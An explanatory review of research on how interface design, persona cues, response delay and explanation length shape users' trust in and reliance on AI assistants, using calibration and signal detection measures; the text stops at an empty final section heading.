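# How interface design and persona affect trust in AI assistants

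## What miscalibrated trust is and how it is measured

Miscalibrated trust is trust in an AI assistant that is higher or lower than the assistant's record warrants. People who ask an assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini a question usually cannot tell from their own knowledge whether the answer is right, so they judge it partly by how it is presented. Psychologists and researchers in human-computer interaction call the features that influence this judgment cues, and run experiments to find out how they change what people believe and accept. Some cues belong to the interface, such as the look of the screen, the length and layout of the text, or a list of sources. Others belong to the persona, the character an assistant presents through its name, face, voice, tone and way of speaking about itself. Some cues go along with accuracy, but many do not, and those can leave users with too much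 or too little trust.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of how people work with automatic systems such as autopilots and process controllers, gives the usual definition of trust in a machine. It treats trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. A person who trusts an AI assistant expects it to give good answers. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting an answer or acting on it without checking. Trustworthiness is a property of the assistant, how good its answers are.

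In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) further divide trustworthiness into actual and perceived, because people judge it from limited signs and can be wrong. Some philosophers object to speaking of trust in AI at all. They think trust requires good will from the trusted party, so a person can only rely on an AI system, as they would on a chair. Everett and colleagues reply that people treat these systems as things they can trust, whether or not they should, which is enough for experiments on users.

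Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. Lee and See use a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust a controller but have no time to switch it on. Self-confidence also affects reliance. When a car navigation aid made errors, drivers in a familiar city lost more trust in it and used it less than drivers in an unfamiliar one.

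People's ratings of an assistant's reliability can differ widely from how much they rely on it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants answer reasoning questions, discuss five of them with an assistant built on a large language model, and then answer again. In the first four discussions, the researchers instructed the model to argue for the right answer always, half the time or never. The fifth tested how this track record affected participants' reliance on the assistant. Participants rated an assistant that had been wrong all four times at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but still followed it on 61% of final questions. This is less surprising given that the final question was the one each participant felt least sure of, so they had little reason to hold on to their own answer. When the final question was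 instead one that participants had confidently got right, and the researchers revealed the correct answers along the way, participants followed such an assistant only 21% of the time.

Everett and colleagues describe a similar gap between stated trust and behaviour in a cross-cultural study of moral advice. Participants said they trusted AI advisers less than human ones, but advice from either shifted their judgements about equally. They also describe the reverse, in which people say they trust a system but don't use it, often because they are anxious about the technology or think the stakes are high.

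Stated trust is still relevant. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), medical doctors made 30 diagnoses with advice from a simulated AI and reported their trust after each. When their first diagnosis differed from the AI's, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses if their trust was low and 40% otherwise. Each condition had only about 20 doctors. Trust also rose and fell with what each doctor had just seen, so the figures show an association more than a cause.

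### Calibration

Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and the system's capability. Overtrust, or trust above that capability, can lead people to rely on a system too much. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty kept relying on a faulty navigation system while the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Distrust, or trust below that capability, can lead people to reject a useful system, as operators in some paper mills did with automatic controllers that could have helped them. Research on AI advice now mostly uses the narrower terms "overreliance", which means accepting a wrong answer, and "underreliance", which means rejecting a right one. Studies of language models also measure the gap between readers' confidence in answers and their accuracy.

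Trust can be calibrated to an assistant's average accuracy and still be nearly useless for deciding which answers to accept. Suppose a user knows that an assistant is right 80% of the time and therefore accepts 80% of its answers, chosen at random. Out of 100 answers, this user will on average accept 16 of the 20 wrong ones and reject 16 of the 80 right ones.

Lee and See also define resolution, which is how finely trust follows differences in capability, and specificity, which is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment or only to the system as a whole. A user whose trust is highly specific might accept an assistant's grammar corrections but check its legal citations. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and found researchers moving in the same direction, from asking whether people trust a system to asking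 whether they can tell its right advice from its wrong advice and act on the difference.

### Two things a cue can do

A cue can make users accept more answers of every kind, or it can help them separate right answers from wrong ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as picking a faint tone out of noise, puts a number on each. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to advice as follows. Let H, the hit rate, be the share of right answers a user accepts, and F, the false alarm rate, the share of wrong answers the user accepts. Then

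d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Discriminability, d′, is zero when the user accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, and it grows as the two rates move apart. Response bias, c, is negative for a user who leans towards accepting answers and positive for one who leans towards rejecting them.

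Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements, on tasks ranging from detecting skin cancer to spotting fake hotel reviews. They counted only cases where the person's own judgement differed from the AI's. On average, people adopted the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong (F). Putting those averages into the formulas gives a d′ of roughly 0.4 and a c of roughly 0.6, which means people were poor at telling good advice from bad and tended to ignore both.

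That seems hard to reconcile with the participants who followed an assistant they had rated unreliable. The form of the advice probably explains part of the difference, since it can determine which of the two errors a study finds. In most of these datasets, the AI gave only a prediction, while Jones and colleagues used a conversational assistant. When they compared the two forms directly, participants agreed with an assistant that had a perfect record on 67% of final questions when it conversed with them and on 25% when it only stated an answer.

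### A worked example

Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A user accepts 90% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones, and answers the question without help after rejecting the assistant's answer. A designer then adds a cue to the assistant.

An uninformative cue, such as a more polished layout, raises acceptance to 96% for correct answers and 84% for wrong ones. An informative cue, such as a warning that appears mostly on wrong answers, changes these rates to 95% and 30%. For simplicity, the rates cover all answers, not just those where the user and assistant disagree, and we assume the user is equally likely to be right on every question where they reject the assistant's answer.

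| | No cue | Uninformative cue | Informative cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 72 | 76.8 | 76 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 12 | 16.8 | 6 |
| Answers rejected | 16 | 6.4 | 18 |
| Total right, if the user alone is right 70% of the time | 83.2 | 81.3 | 88.6 |
| Total right, if 50% | 80 | 80 | 85 |
| Total right, if 30% | 76.8 | 78.7 | 81.4 |
| Discriminability, d′ | 1.03 | 0.76 | 2.17 |
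| Response bias, c | −0.77 | −1.37 | −0.56 |

The uninformative cue raises accepted errors from 12 to 16.8, and the informative cue cuts them to 6. A cue's overall effect also depends on how accurate users are on their own, because a user who rejects an answer has to come up with another. The uninformative cue leads users to accept 9.6 answers they would have rejected, of which 4.8 are right and 4.8 are wrong. Accepting these answers hurts a user who would have been right 70% of the time, makes no difference to one who would have been right 50% of the time, and helps one who would have been right 30% of the time. The informative cue helps users at all three levels of accuracy.

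Besides shifting bias, the cue reduces the user's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. It leads the user to accept 60% of the answers they would otherwise have rejected, whether or not those answers are right, and this lowers d′ from 1.03 to 0.76. If the cue had only shifted bias, raising acceptance of right answers to 96% would have raised acceptance of wrong ones to 76.5% instead of 84%.

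More trust is not always harmful, and the amount of harm depends on both the user and the assistant. If the same cue were used with an assistant that is right 95 times in 100, about 83% of the extra answers people accepted because of it would be right. Accepted errors would still rise from 3 to 4.2, but only a user who could get more than 83% of those extra questions right alone would be worse off. The hotel review dataset in Berger and colleagues is close to this case. The AI spotted fake reviews with 87% accuracy, compared with 51% for people alone, so accepting more of its advice would have helped people even without any gain in discernment.

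*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) measures the same distinction as lost score. It compares the actual user with an ideal one who accepts advice equally often but picks the best cases for it. The difference between their scores is discrimination loss. Reliance loss is what the ideal user would gain by also changing how often they accept advice. If the person and the AI are both guessing, every level of reliance gives the same poor score, so overreliance doesn't lower it. All these scores treat errors as equal, even though a wrong drug dose is more serious than a wrong film date.

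### What each measure records

Questionnaires measure trust as an attitude. Everett and colleagues list scales of 3 to 40 items, where some items cover the system's reliability and others its integrity or sincerity. A warm persona could raise ratings of integrity and sincerity without changing how accurate the user thinks the system is, so a higher total on a mixed scale is ambiguous. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which collected ratings, and concluded that such ratings do not necessarily show whether people rely on the right advice.

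Acceptance rates measure behaviour, but the simplest ones do not separate right advice from wrong. Eight of the 22 experiments reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they switched to its answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that agreement also does not show reliance when a person's first answer already matches the advice. Experimenters in 20 of the 22 studies therefore asked people for an answer, showed them the advice, and asked again. This makes the experiments less realistic, because few people write down their own answer before consulting a chatbot. Committing to an answer first is also known to reduce overreliance, so two-step experiments may understate how readily people accept answers in ordinary use.

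Source checking measures how much effort users put into verifying an assistant's answers. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI system's verdicts on factual claims, and logged whether they opened the two documents behind each verdict. About 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. In earlier studies, where the evidence was on other sites, between 10% and 28% of people clicked the links to it. The measure clearly depends on how easy the evidence is to reach, and people may open a document without reading it. But source checking can separate users who accept an answer after checking it from those who accept it unchecked and so rely on the assistant more, which acceptance alone cannot do.

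Warren and colleagues also report that people who stated higher trust accepted more verdicts, with a correlation of .425 across the whole sample. But the correlations they give for each of the three conditions are all negative. These results are hard to reconcile, so the .425 figure deserves little weight.

Incentivised judgements pay people for correct answers, which gives them a reason to report the answer they believe. Srinivasan and Thomason paid the doctors in their study a fixed fee plus ten cents for each correct final decision, though that is a far smaller stake than a patient's health. Economists' trust games go further by having one player send money to another in the hope of a return. Everett and colleagues doubt that the game carries over when the second player is an AI, because an AI system is unlikely to value money as a person does, and the amount the first player sends may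 have little to do with expecting correct answers.

### Why accuracy has to stay fixed

If a company releases a new interface together with a better model, users may rightly trust the assistant more. Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, distinguish a model's trustworthiness from the cues that convey it. They discuss testing whether trust is warranted by changing how trustworthy the model is and seeing whether users' trust changes with it. Research on presentation needs the reverse test, in which the experimenter keeps the answers identical and changes only the cue, so that any change in trust or acceptance comes from the cue.

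The set of answers must also include both right and wrong ones. Otherwise, any rise in acceptance looks like progress when all the answers are right, and when all are wrong, a cue that makes people more gullible looks the same as one that makes them more accepting of everything. Warren and colleagues met both conditions, since every group saw the same eight claims and verdicts, and half of the verdicts were wrong. People who saw only a verdict and a certainty score accepted 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. Those who also read a written justification accepted 76% and 39%. The differences are too small to distinguish from chance, but a rise in both rates is what we would expect from a cue that makes people accept more verdicts without helping them tell right from wrong.

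Experiments of this kind contain far more errors than a good assistant makes, so their rates, such as the share of wrong answers people accept, apply to daily use better than their counts. If people accept 36% of wrong answers, they accept 18 errors per hundred answers when half are wrong, but fewer than two when one in twenty is. Even the rates may not hold, because people may scrutinize an assistant's wrong answers less when it is nearly always right. Lee and See cite flight-simulator studies in which people managing several tasks, including experienced pilots, missed failures in highly reliable automation.

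## How visual design changes judgements of competence

Most research on how the look of a screen affects people's judgement predates chatbots. Researchers tested cash machines, online shops and websites, and often asked about usability, which is how easily people can get things done with a system. An assistant can be easy to use and still give wrong answers, but these studies show that people readily judge how well something works by how it looks.

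### Cash machines and websites

In *What is beautiful is usable*, Tractinsky, Katz and Ikar (2000) had 132 engineering students try out a simulated cash machine. The students first rated nine layouts of the same screen elements for beauty, ease of use and amount of information. Each student then did 11 tasks, such as withdrawing cash or checking a balance, on a layout they had rated as attractive, average or unattractive. For half of the students, the researchers made the machine harder to use. It responded more slowly, some buttons failed on the first press, and one task had no shortcut. These students took 37.5 seconds per task on average, compared with 23.5 seconds for the rest.

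Before using the machine, students expected the layouts they found beautiful to be easier to use, with a correlation of .66. After they had used it, the correlation was .71. Students with an attractive layout rated the machine as easier to use than students with an unattractive one, while delays and faulty buttons made no significant difference to the ratings. The attractive layouts did not help anyone work faster, so by that measure they were no easier to use. Students' ratings of the amount of information were only weakly related to their ratings of beauty, so they were not just giving high marks for everything.

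Surprisingly, students told to work as fast as possible did not rate a machine lower for adding 14 seconds to each task. But the test was a single short session with one question for each quality, and all the students were studying industrial engineering. The gap in perceived beauty also narrowed with use, as students rated the looks of attractive layouts lower afterwards than before and those of unattractive layouts higher. Tractinsky and colleagues suggest that people adapt to a system they have to use, though extreme first ratings also tend to move towards the average when people rate the same thing again.

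People form opinions about looks almost at once. *The role of visual complexity and prototypicality regarding first impression of websites* (Tuch, Presslaber and colleagues, 2012) reviews experiments by Lindgaard and colleagues (2006) in which people rated how appealing they found screenshots of web pages. Ratings after 50 milliseconds of viewing correlated at .97 with ratings after 500 milliseconds. In another experiment, ratings after 500 milliseconds correlated at .98 with ratings given without a time limit. Nobody can read a page in 50 milliseconds, so the fastest ratings can hardly reflect anything except its look.

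After 50 milliseconds, people's trust in a page seems closely linked to how appealing they find it. In a later experiment by Lindgaard's group (2011), 48 people rated pages for appeal, trustworthiness and usability after seeing them for that long, and all three ratings depended mainly on appeal. Individual judgements of trust are less stable than the averages suggest, though. Albert and colleagues (2009) showed 64 people the same sites twice, for 50 milliseconds each time. The average trust ratings from the two rounds correlated, but only about half of the participants were consistent.

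Robins and Holmes (2008) presented the content of 21 websites in a better-looking and a worse-looking version, and 20 people judged the same content more credible in the better-looking one. Kelly (2010), in *Consumer Health Information Websites with High Visual Design Ratings*, reviews a follow-up in which health websites rated highly for design also tended to be rated highly for credibility. *The Future of Digital Society*, a recent experiment with 27 students, found that they trusted attractive versions of educational and commercial platforms more than plain, functional ones. The samples are small, and the studies measured whether people found a site credible, so they don't show whether those judgements were correct.

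In the largest study of this kind, *How Do People Evaluate a Web Site's Credibility?* (Fogg, Soohoo and colleagues, 2002), 2,684 people compared two live websites on the same subject, such as health or finance, and said which was more credible and why. Of their 2,440 comments, 46.1% mentioned "design look", which covered layout, typography, colours and images. One participant complained that a site "looks like some adolescent boys in a garage threw this together". The structure of the information appeared in 28.5% of comments, its accuracy in 14.3%, and the identity of the site's operator in 8.8%. Fewer than 1% mentioned a privacy policy.

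The 46.1% figure includes every comment that mentioned design, favourably or not, even if the comment also covered other topics, so it does not show that looks decided nearly half of the judgements. The researchers note that "design look" may also have been their broadest category. Participants were earning a five-dollar donation for a charity and had no personal need for the information, which probably made them less thorough. In a parallel study, 15 health and finance experts paid far less attention to looks and more to the quality of the information.

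The study's rankings were also fairly sensible. Of the ten health sites, participants ranked those of the Mayo Clinic, InteliHealth and the US National Institutes of Health highest. People who judge partly by looks can still reach reasonable conclusions if reliable organisations also tend to pay for good design. How far this holds for AI assistants depends on why people infer quality from looks, and on whether assistants that look good also tend to give good answers.

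### Why people read quality into looks

Tractinsky and colleagues suggest several explanations. People may have learned that makers who take care over one part of a product usually take care over the rest. An attractive screen may put users in a better mood, which improves their opinion of everything about the system. Or there may be a halo effect, in which one good quality raises people's judgement of unrelated ones. The results don't show which explanation is right, because the experiment recorded only the students' ratings and not how they arrived at them.

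The idea of a halo effect comes partly from research on physical attractiveness. Dion and colleagues (1972) found that people expect good-looking strangers to have better personalities. But Eagly and colleagues, in a review cited by Tractinsky and colleagues, found that the effect was strong for social skills, weaker for intellectual competence, and absent for traits such as integrity. If people judge machines the same way, beauty should increase an assistant's likeability more than its perceived accuracy.

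In an experiment reported in *How a Rounded Aesthetic Translates Beauty to Function and Prosociality*, 187 people saw a bill-splitting app with either rounded or angular corners. They found the rounded version more beautiful and warmer, which made it seem easier to use. The warmth also made them more willing to give leftover money to a local charity. So a small change in shape can affect what people intend to do without first making the app seem more competent.

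People also use looks to guess who made something. *Quantifying Visualization Vibes* (Morgenstern, Fox and colleagues, 2025) asked people to imagine coming across charts on social media and to describe their impressions. Participants readily inferred what kind of person or organisation had made a chart, even when all its text was placeholders. The paper concludes that such guesses may influence trust. The remark about boys in a garage is the same sort of inference, from a sloppy page to an amateur maker, and it is reasonable as long as only serious organisations can afford a polished page.

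Another possible explanation is processing fluency, or how easily something is read or taken in, because people tend to mistake ease for truth or quality. In experiments compatible with this explanation, Tuch, Presslaber and colleagues showed people 119 screenshots of websites that varied in visual complexity and in how closely they resembled a typical site of their kind. People liked simple, typical pages best, and both features affected their ratings even after 17 milliseconds. Simple, familiar designs are presumably easier to take in, but the researchers measured appeal, not ease of processing or belief. The usual chatbot screen, a nearly empty page with a text box, is very simple and now familiar, so these results suggest that people should find it appealing before they read anything.

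All of these explanations assume that the user has noticed the design. Fogg, in *Prominence-Interpretation Theory*, makes this an explicit condition. He proposes that an element of a website affects its credibility only if users notice it and then make a judgement about it:

credibility impact = prominence × interpretation

Prominence is the likelihood that a user notices an element of a site, and interpretation is the value, good or bad, that the user assigns to it. If a privacy policy would raise a site's credibility by 2 points on a ten-point scale among visitors who notice it, but only 1 in 100 do, its average effect is 0.02 points. If a tidy layout adds half a point and 90 in 100 visitors notice it, its average effect is 0.45 points, more than 20 times as large.

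Fogg uses the theory to explain two findings that seemed to conflict. In a telephone poll of 1,500 American internet users, people said a privacy policy was vital to a site's credibility. Yet when the Stanford team sent people to real websites, almost nobody mentioned one. The poll question included privacy policies, so it measured only how people interpret them, whereas visitors to real sites rarely noticed them. Surveys about which chatbot features users trust have the same weakness.

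Fogg also applies the theory to users with a lot at stake. He cites a 1999 experiment in which typing errors damaged a page's credibility more when readers needed the information more urgently, and suggests that motivated readers notice more. A better-known theory of persuasion, the elaboration likelihood model, predicts that people rely less on surface features such as appearance when they have both the motivation and the ability to examine the content. Fogg and colleagues therefore expected looks to matter less, but still somewhat, to highly involved visitors. The ability condition is important for AI assistants because someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar illness is highly motivated but may not know enough to judge the answer, and so may have little besides surface features to go on.

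Fogg calls the theory preliminary and admits that it can seem like organised common sense. He gives no way to measure prominence and interpretation independently of the results they are meant to explain, so the theory is easy to fit to a finding afterwards. Its firmest prediction, and the hardest to dispute, is that a cue nobody notices has no effect.

### When looks matter less

*Is beautiful really usable?* (Tuch, Roth and colleagues, 2012) reached nearly the opposite result to the cash-machine study of twelve years earlier. The researchers built four versions of an online shop by combining attractive or unattractive looks with good or poor usability. Each of the 80 participants searched one version for specific items and rated its beauty and usability before and after. The shop's looks did not affect how usable people found it, but people who had struggled with a badly organised shop rated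 it as less beautiful afterwards. The researchers suggest that frustration lowered participants' opinion of the shop's looks.

With about 20 people per version, the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest effect of looks. The paper also limits its claim to cases with a large difference in usability and a medium to large one in beauty. Those conditions may explain why the two experiments disagree. The cash machine was slow but still worked, and students may not have found a few extra seconds unusual, so looks could still shape their opinion. Poor usability in the shop was harder to overlook. The simplest reading of both results is that looks influence people most when they learn little from their own experience, and that a bad enough experience overrides a good first impression.

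Other evidence supports this. The students' expectations of the cash machine's ease of use correlated at only .48 with their ratings after using it. *Expected usability is not a valid indicator of experienced usability* reaches the conclusion in its title for websites. In a study that Tuch, Presslaber and colleagues review, people who saw pages only briefly preferred the attractive ones, but not when the researchers had given them a context for using the pages.

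Experience should correct users' opinions of how convenient an AI assistant is sooner than their opinions of how accurate it is. An inconvenient assistant, like a badly designed shop, frustrates people while they are using it, so they soon notice. A wrong answer frustrates them only if they already know better or discover the error later.

Attractive design may also help people do tasks better, which would partly justify their good opinion of it. *Visual aesthetics and performance* (Thielsch, Scharfen and colleagues, 2019) combined 25 studies, with 3,025 participants in total, that compared how well people did tasks on more and less attractive interfaces. On average, people did 0.12 standard deviations better with the more attractive interface (g = 0.12), which means the average person using one does better than about 55% of people using a less attractive one. The results varied widely between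 studies, and neither the type of task nor the way of measuring performance explained why. *Experimental investigation on the effects of website aesthetics on user performance* (Thielsch, Haines and Flacke, 2019), a separate web experiment with 331 people, found no significant overall effect.

A newer meta-analysis by Schlamann, Nestler and Thielsch found a larger benefit. The University of Wuppertal's *Aesthetics as a performance booster* (2026) describes the benefit as small to medium, which conventionally means a g between 0.2 and 0.5. The meta-analysis covered 31 studies with 18,794 participants and found no evidence that attractive design generally makes people perform worse. It included only studies in which users perceived one design as more attractive than the other. This probably explains some of the increase, because a difference that users do not see is unlikely to help them. Results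 still varied considerably between studies.

If people do slightly better on attractive interfaces, some of the higher usability ratings may be deserved. *Exploring the Boundary Conditions of the Effect of Aesthetics on Perceived Usability* suggests that its participants may have rated a system as more usable because they noticed themselves doing better on it. This explanation cannot account for the cash-machine result, where the attractive layouts saved no time.

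These benefits concern how well people perform tasks on a screen, not directly whether the information on it is right. An attractive website might at least be a sign of a well-funded organisation with reliable content. This link is weaker for AI assistants, because different developers can pay to use the same language model and build any interface they like for it. A polished interface is then a sign of a good model only if the companies with the best models also make the best-looking products.

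If good visual design indicates a better assistant, it can help users choose one, but it does not help them decide which of its answers to accept. The colours, typeface and layout of the screen stay the same whether an answer is right or wrong, although bold text and lists can vary between answers. In signal detection theory, the look of the screen can shift response bias by making users more willing to accept answers in general. It cannot act as a cue that improves discriminability, which is how well users distinguish right answers from wrong ones, though a clearer screen might do so indirectly by making answers easier to check.

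### Evidence from AI systems

The most direct test would show everyone the same right and wrong chatbot answers, on either a polished or a plain screen, and count how many of each kind people accept. The closest experiments on AI systems are small or change something besides the visual design. The claim that visual polish makes people trust a chatbot's answers is therefore largely extrapolated from research on websites. The claim is plausible, but websites differ from chatbots in ways that could matter. For example, people visit many websites briefly but use the same assistant day after day.

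*eXtended Artificial Intelligence* (Wienrich and Latoschik, 2021) controlled the answers most strictly, though its system was a quiz adviser in virtual reality. Thirty students answered 40 difficult multiple-choice questions. After each first guess, a floating sphere recommended an answer aloud, and the student could switch to it before learning which answer was correct. The researchers scripted the advice to be right every time for some students and 75% of the time for others. Each student saw the adviser both as a plain white sphere and as one with a metallic pattern, which an earlier test had shown to look more complex.

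Students rated the adviser that was always right as more competent and more trustworthy, whatever it looked like. They found the plain sphere friendlier than the patterned one. This fits the idea that looks affect likeability more than perceived competence. It also fits the online-shop result, because the students learned after every question whether the advice had been right. People who ask a chatbot for information rarely get such feedback. The paper also has errors that make it hard to rely on. Its table of statistics lists the effects on competence and trust under appearance, while the text attributes them to correctness, so the column headings are probably swapped. According to the text, the patterned sphere seemed less risky, but according to the summary, the plain one did.

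In *Exploring the Influence of User Interface on User Trust in Generative AI*, Ahmadianmanzary and Ouhbi had nine students use ChatGPT and three invented assistants that differed in avatar and, in one case, typeface. A hidden operator passed on answers from ChatGPT for all three invented assistants. The researchers discarded two students' responses after technical problems. Five of the remaining seven students named the assistant with a mechanical logo and a robotic typeface as the least trustworthy or among the least trustworthy. The researchers conclude that design significantly influences trust.

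The seven students' ratings support a narrower conclusion. They gave the robotic-looking assistant an average of 3.9 out of 5 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.7 and 3.9 for the others. It scored lower only on whether its interface inspired confidence (3.0, compared with 3.4 and 3.6) and whether students felt comfortable conversing with it. Students also asked their own questions, so the answers varied, and some students cited these answers as their reason for trusting or distrusting an assistant. Reputation seems to have mattered more than design. Six of the seven put ChatGPT among the most trustworthy, several because it was famous or widely used, although ChatGPT also generated all of the other assistants' answers.

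Presenting information as a conversation may affect trust more than decoration does. Ahmadianmanzary and Ouhbi cite Gupta and colleagues (2022), who found that people considered a text-based chat more trustworthy than a graphical web interface for a system that helps people make decisions. The comparison by Jones and colleagues is consistent with this, since people followed their assistant far more often when it conversed than when it only stated an answer. But conversation also let that assistant argue for its answer. Isolating the effect of format would require presenting the same words as a chat and as static text.

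The timing of an answer is also part of the interface, and it has been tested in a larger study. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people did three short tasks with the help of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Some people wrote or brainstormed, such as by inventing a slogan, and others asked for advice, such as on a friend's career change. The researchers delayed the start of each answer by 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the group. After that, the text appeared at the same speed for everyone.

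People who waited longer rated the answers as more thoughtful. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 5.76 after 2 seconds, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20 seconds. People also rated answers as more useful after 9 seconds than after 2 (6.44 compared with 6.19), but not significantly more useful after 20 seconds than after either shorter wait. The differences are small, and people saw different answers because they wrote their own prompts. But the same model produced every answer and the researchers assigned the delays at random, so differences in answer quality are unlikely to explain the ratings.

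Participants' comments fit Fogg's account, in which people notice something and then interpret it. Only about a quarter of people in the 2-second groups noticed a delay, compared with about 80% in the 20-second groups. Of the 140 people who noticed one, 45% said it made little or no difference, 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, and 14% suspected a technical problem such as a poor connection. How people interpret a delay also depends on what they expect. Tan and colleagues cite research on web search in which users preferred to click on the faster-loading of two pages with identical content.

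The delays did not significantly change how much people said they trusted the information. They also did not change people's behaviour, such as how many prompts they wrote or how often they copied text from the answers. The experiment therefore shows that waiting can improve people's impression of an answer, but not that it makes them rely on the answer more. The tasks had no right or wrong solutions, so the experiment could not measure whether people accepted more errors.

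Waiting time, unlike screen colours, can carry information about a particular answer. Some models take longer because they work through a problem in more steps, which often makes them more accurate. In this experiment, the longer waits carried no such information because the server delayed text that the model had already begun to produce.

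## Length, formatting and fluency of answers

Length and layout vary between answers, unlike the look of the screen, so users could in principle learn something about a particular answer from them. In the conversations analysed in *User Prompting Strategies and ChatGPT Contextual Adaptation Shape Conversational Information-Seeking Experiences* (2025), ChatGPT's answers had on average about 11 bold passages, 7 bullet points and 3 headings.

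Experiments show that longer explanations make people more confident in an answer without helping them tell whether it is right. The evidence on bold text and lists is weaker, because it comes mostly from people voting for the answer they prefer.

### The model's confidence and people's confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared language models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in those answers after reading them. The study used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini and Google's PaLM2.

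A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers took the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and rescaled them to add up to 1. The model's confidence was the rescaled probability of the letter it chose, such as 0.46 for C. Trivia questions had no options, so the researchers had the model answer, asked it whether that answer was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "true" as its confidence. Chatbot users normally don't see these numbers.

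Participants saw a question with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The two main experiments had 301 participants, who each judged 40 questions. The researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence ranged from low to high. This made the sets difficult, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. Few participants had expert knowledge of the topics, so most had to judge mainly by the explanation.

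The first measure is expected calibration error, which shows how far confidence is from accuracy:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |confₘ − accₘ|

To calculate the error, the researchers sorted the N judgements into bins by confidence. Bin m contains nₘ judgements with an average confidence of confₘ, and accₘ is the share of the answers that were right. Suppose half of the judgements average 90% confidence and 60% of the answers are right, while the other half average 50% confidence and 50% of the answers are right. The error is then 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15. The calibration gap is the difference between people's error and the model's.

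The second measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The discrimination gap is the difference between the model's AUC and people's.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error: model | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Calibration error: people, default explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
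| Calibration error: people, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| AUC: model | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUC: people, default explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| AUC: people, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

With default explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, while the models' probabilities separated them fairly well. If confidence in right and wrong answers follows bell curves of equal width, the people's AUCs correspond to a d′ of 0.3 to 0.4 and the models' to about 0.9 to 1.1. Berger and colleagues' averages for AI advice in general imply a similar d′ for people, roughly 0.4.

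The calibration gap was less consistent. It was about 0.16 for GPT-3.5 and 0.14 for PaLM2, mostly because people overestimated the models' accuracy, but only 0.02 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o answered the trivia questions and the other two answered the multiple-choice ones, so the smaller gap could come from the model or the type of question. All three models are now old, and both gaps may differ with current ones.

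### Longer explanations

In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues paired each answer with one of nine versions of an explanation, which combined three levels of stated confidence with three lengths. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. The briefest version had about nine words and gave only the answer and the stated confidence, without reasons.

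People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones. The data were 25 times as likely if length had an effect as if it had none. People were also more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers without reasons, and the evidence for this was even stronger. But the longer text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the data were about four times as likely if there was no real difference as if there was one. Length therefore acted like the uninformative cue in the worked example, raising belief in right and wrong answers alike.

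Both AUCs are below the figure of about 0.59 for default explanations. This is probably because the researchers varied the stated confidence regardless of how sure the model was, so the wording often misled people.

The experiment did not completely isolate length. The researchers used different prompts for the long and short explanations, so the long ones also contained more and different reasons. One of the short explanations in the paper casts doubt on answer A and then gives D as the correct answer. The result is best read as showing that more explanation raises confidence, whether through the number of words or through the impression that the model has reasons. Steyvers and colleagues favour the first explanation, that people read superficially and treat length as a sign of accuracy. They cite a study of academic peer review in which people found longer reviews more persuasive even though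 they contained no more information.

In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 participants set a slider to show how likely they thought a factual claim was to be true, or how far they agreed with an opinion, then read an AI response and set the slider again. Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs the most. Very confident responses also shifted people's ratings but persuaded fewer people to change sides. The detailed responses contained more facts, statistics and citations, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of length.

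There is some evidence against an effect of length. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), about 400 people conversed with an assistant, and those who received longer or more readable answers were not measurably more persuaded. The analysis was only correlational, and the answers differed little in length. Steyvers and colleagues tested a far larger difference, between a full paragraph and a single sentence. Both results could be right if giving some explanation is much more convincing than giving none, but making it somewhat longer adds little.

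### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

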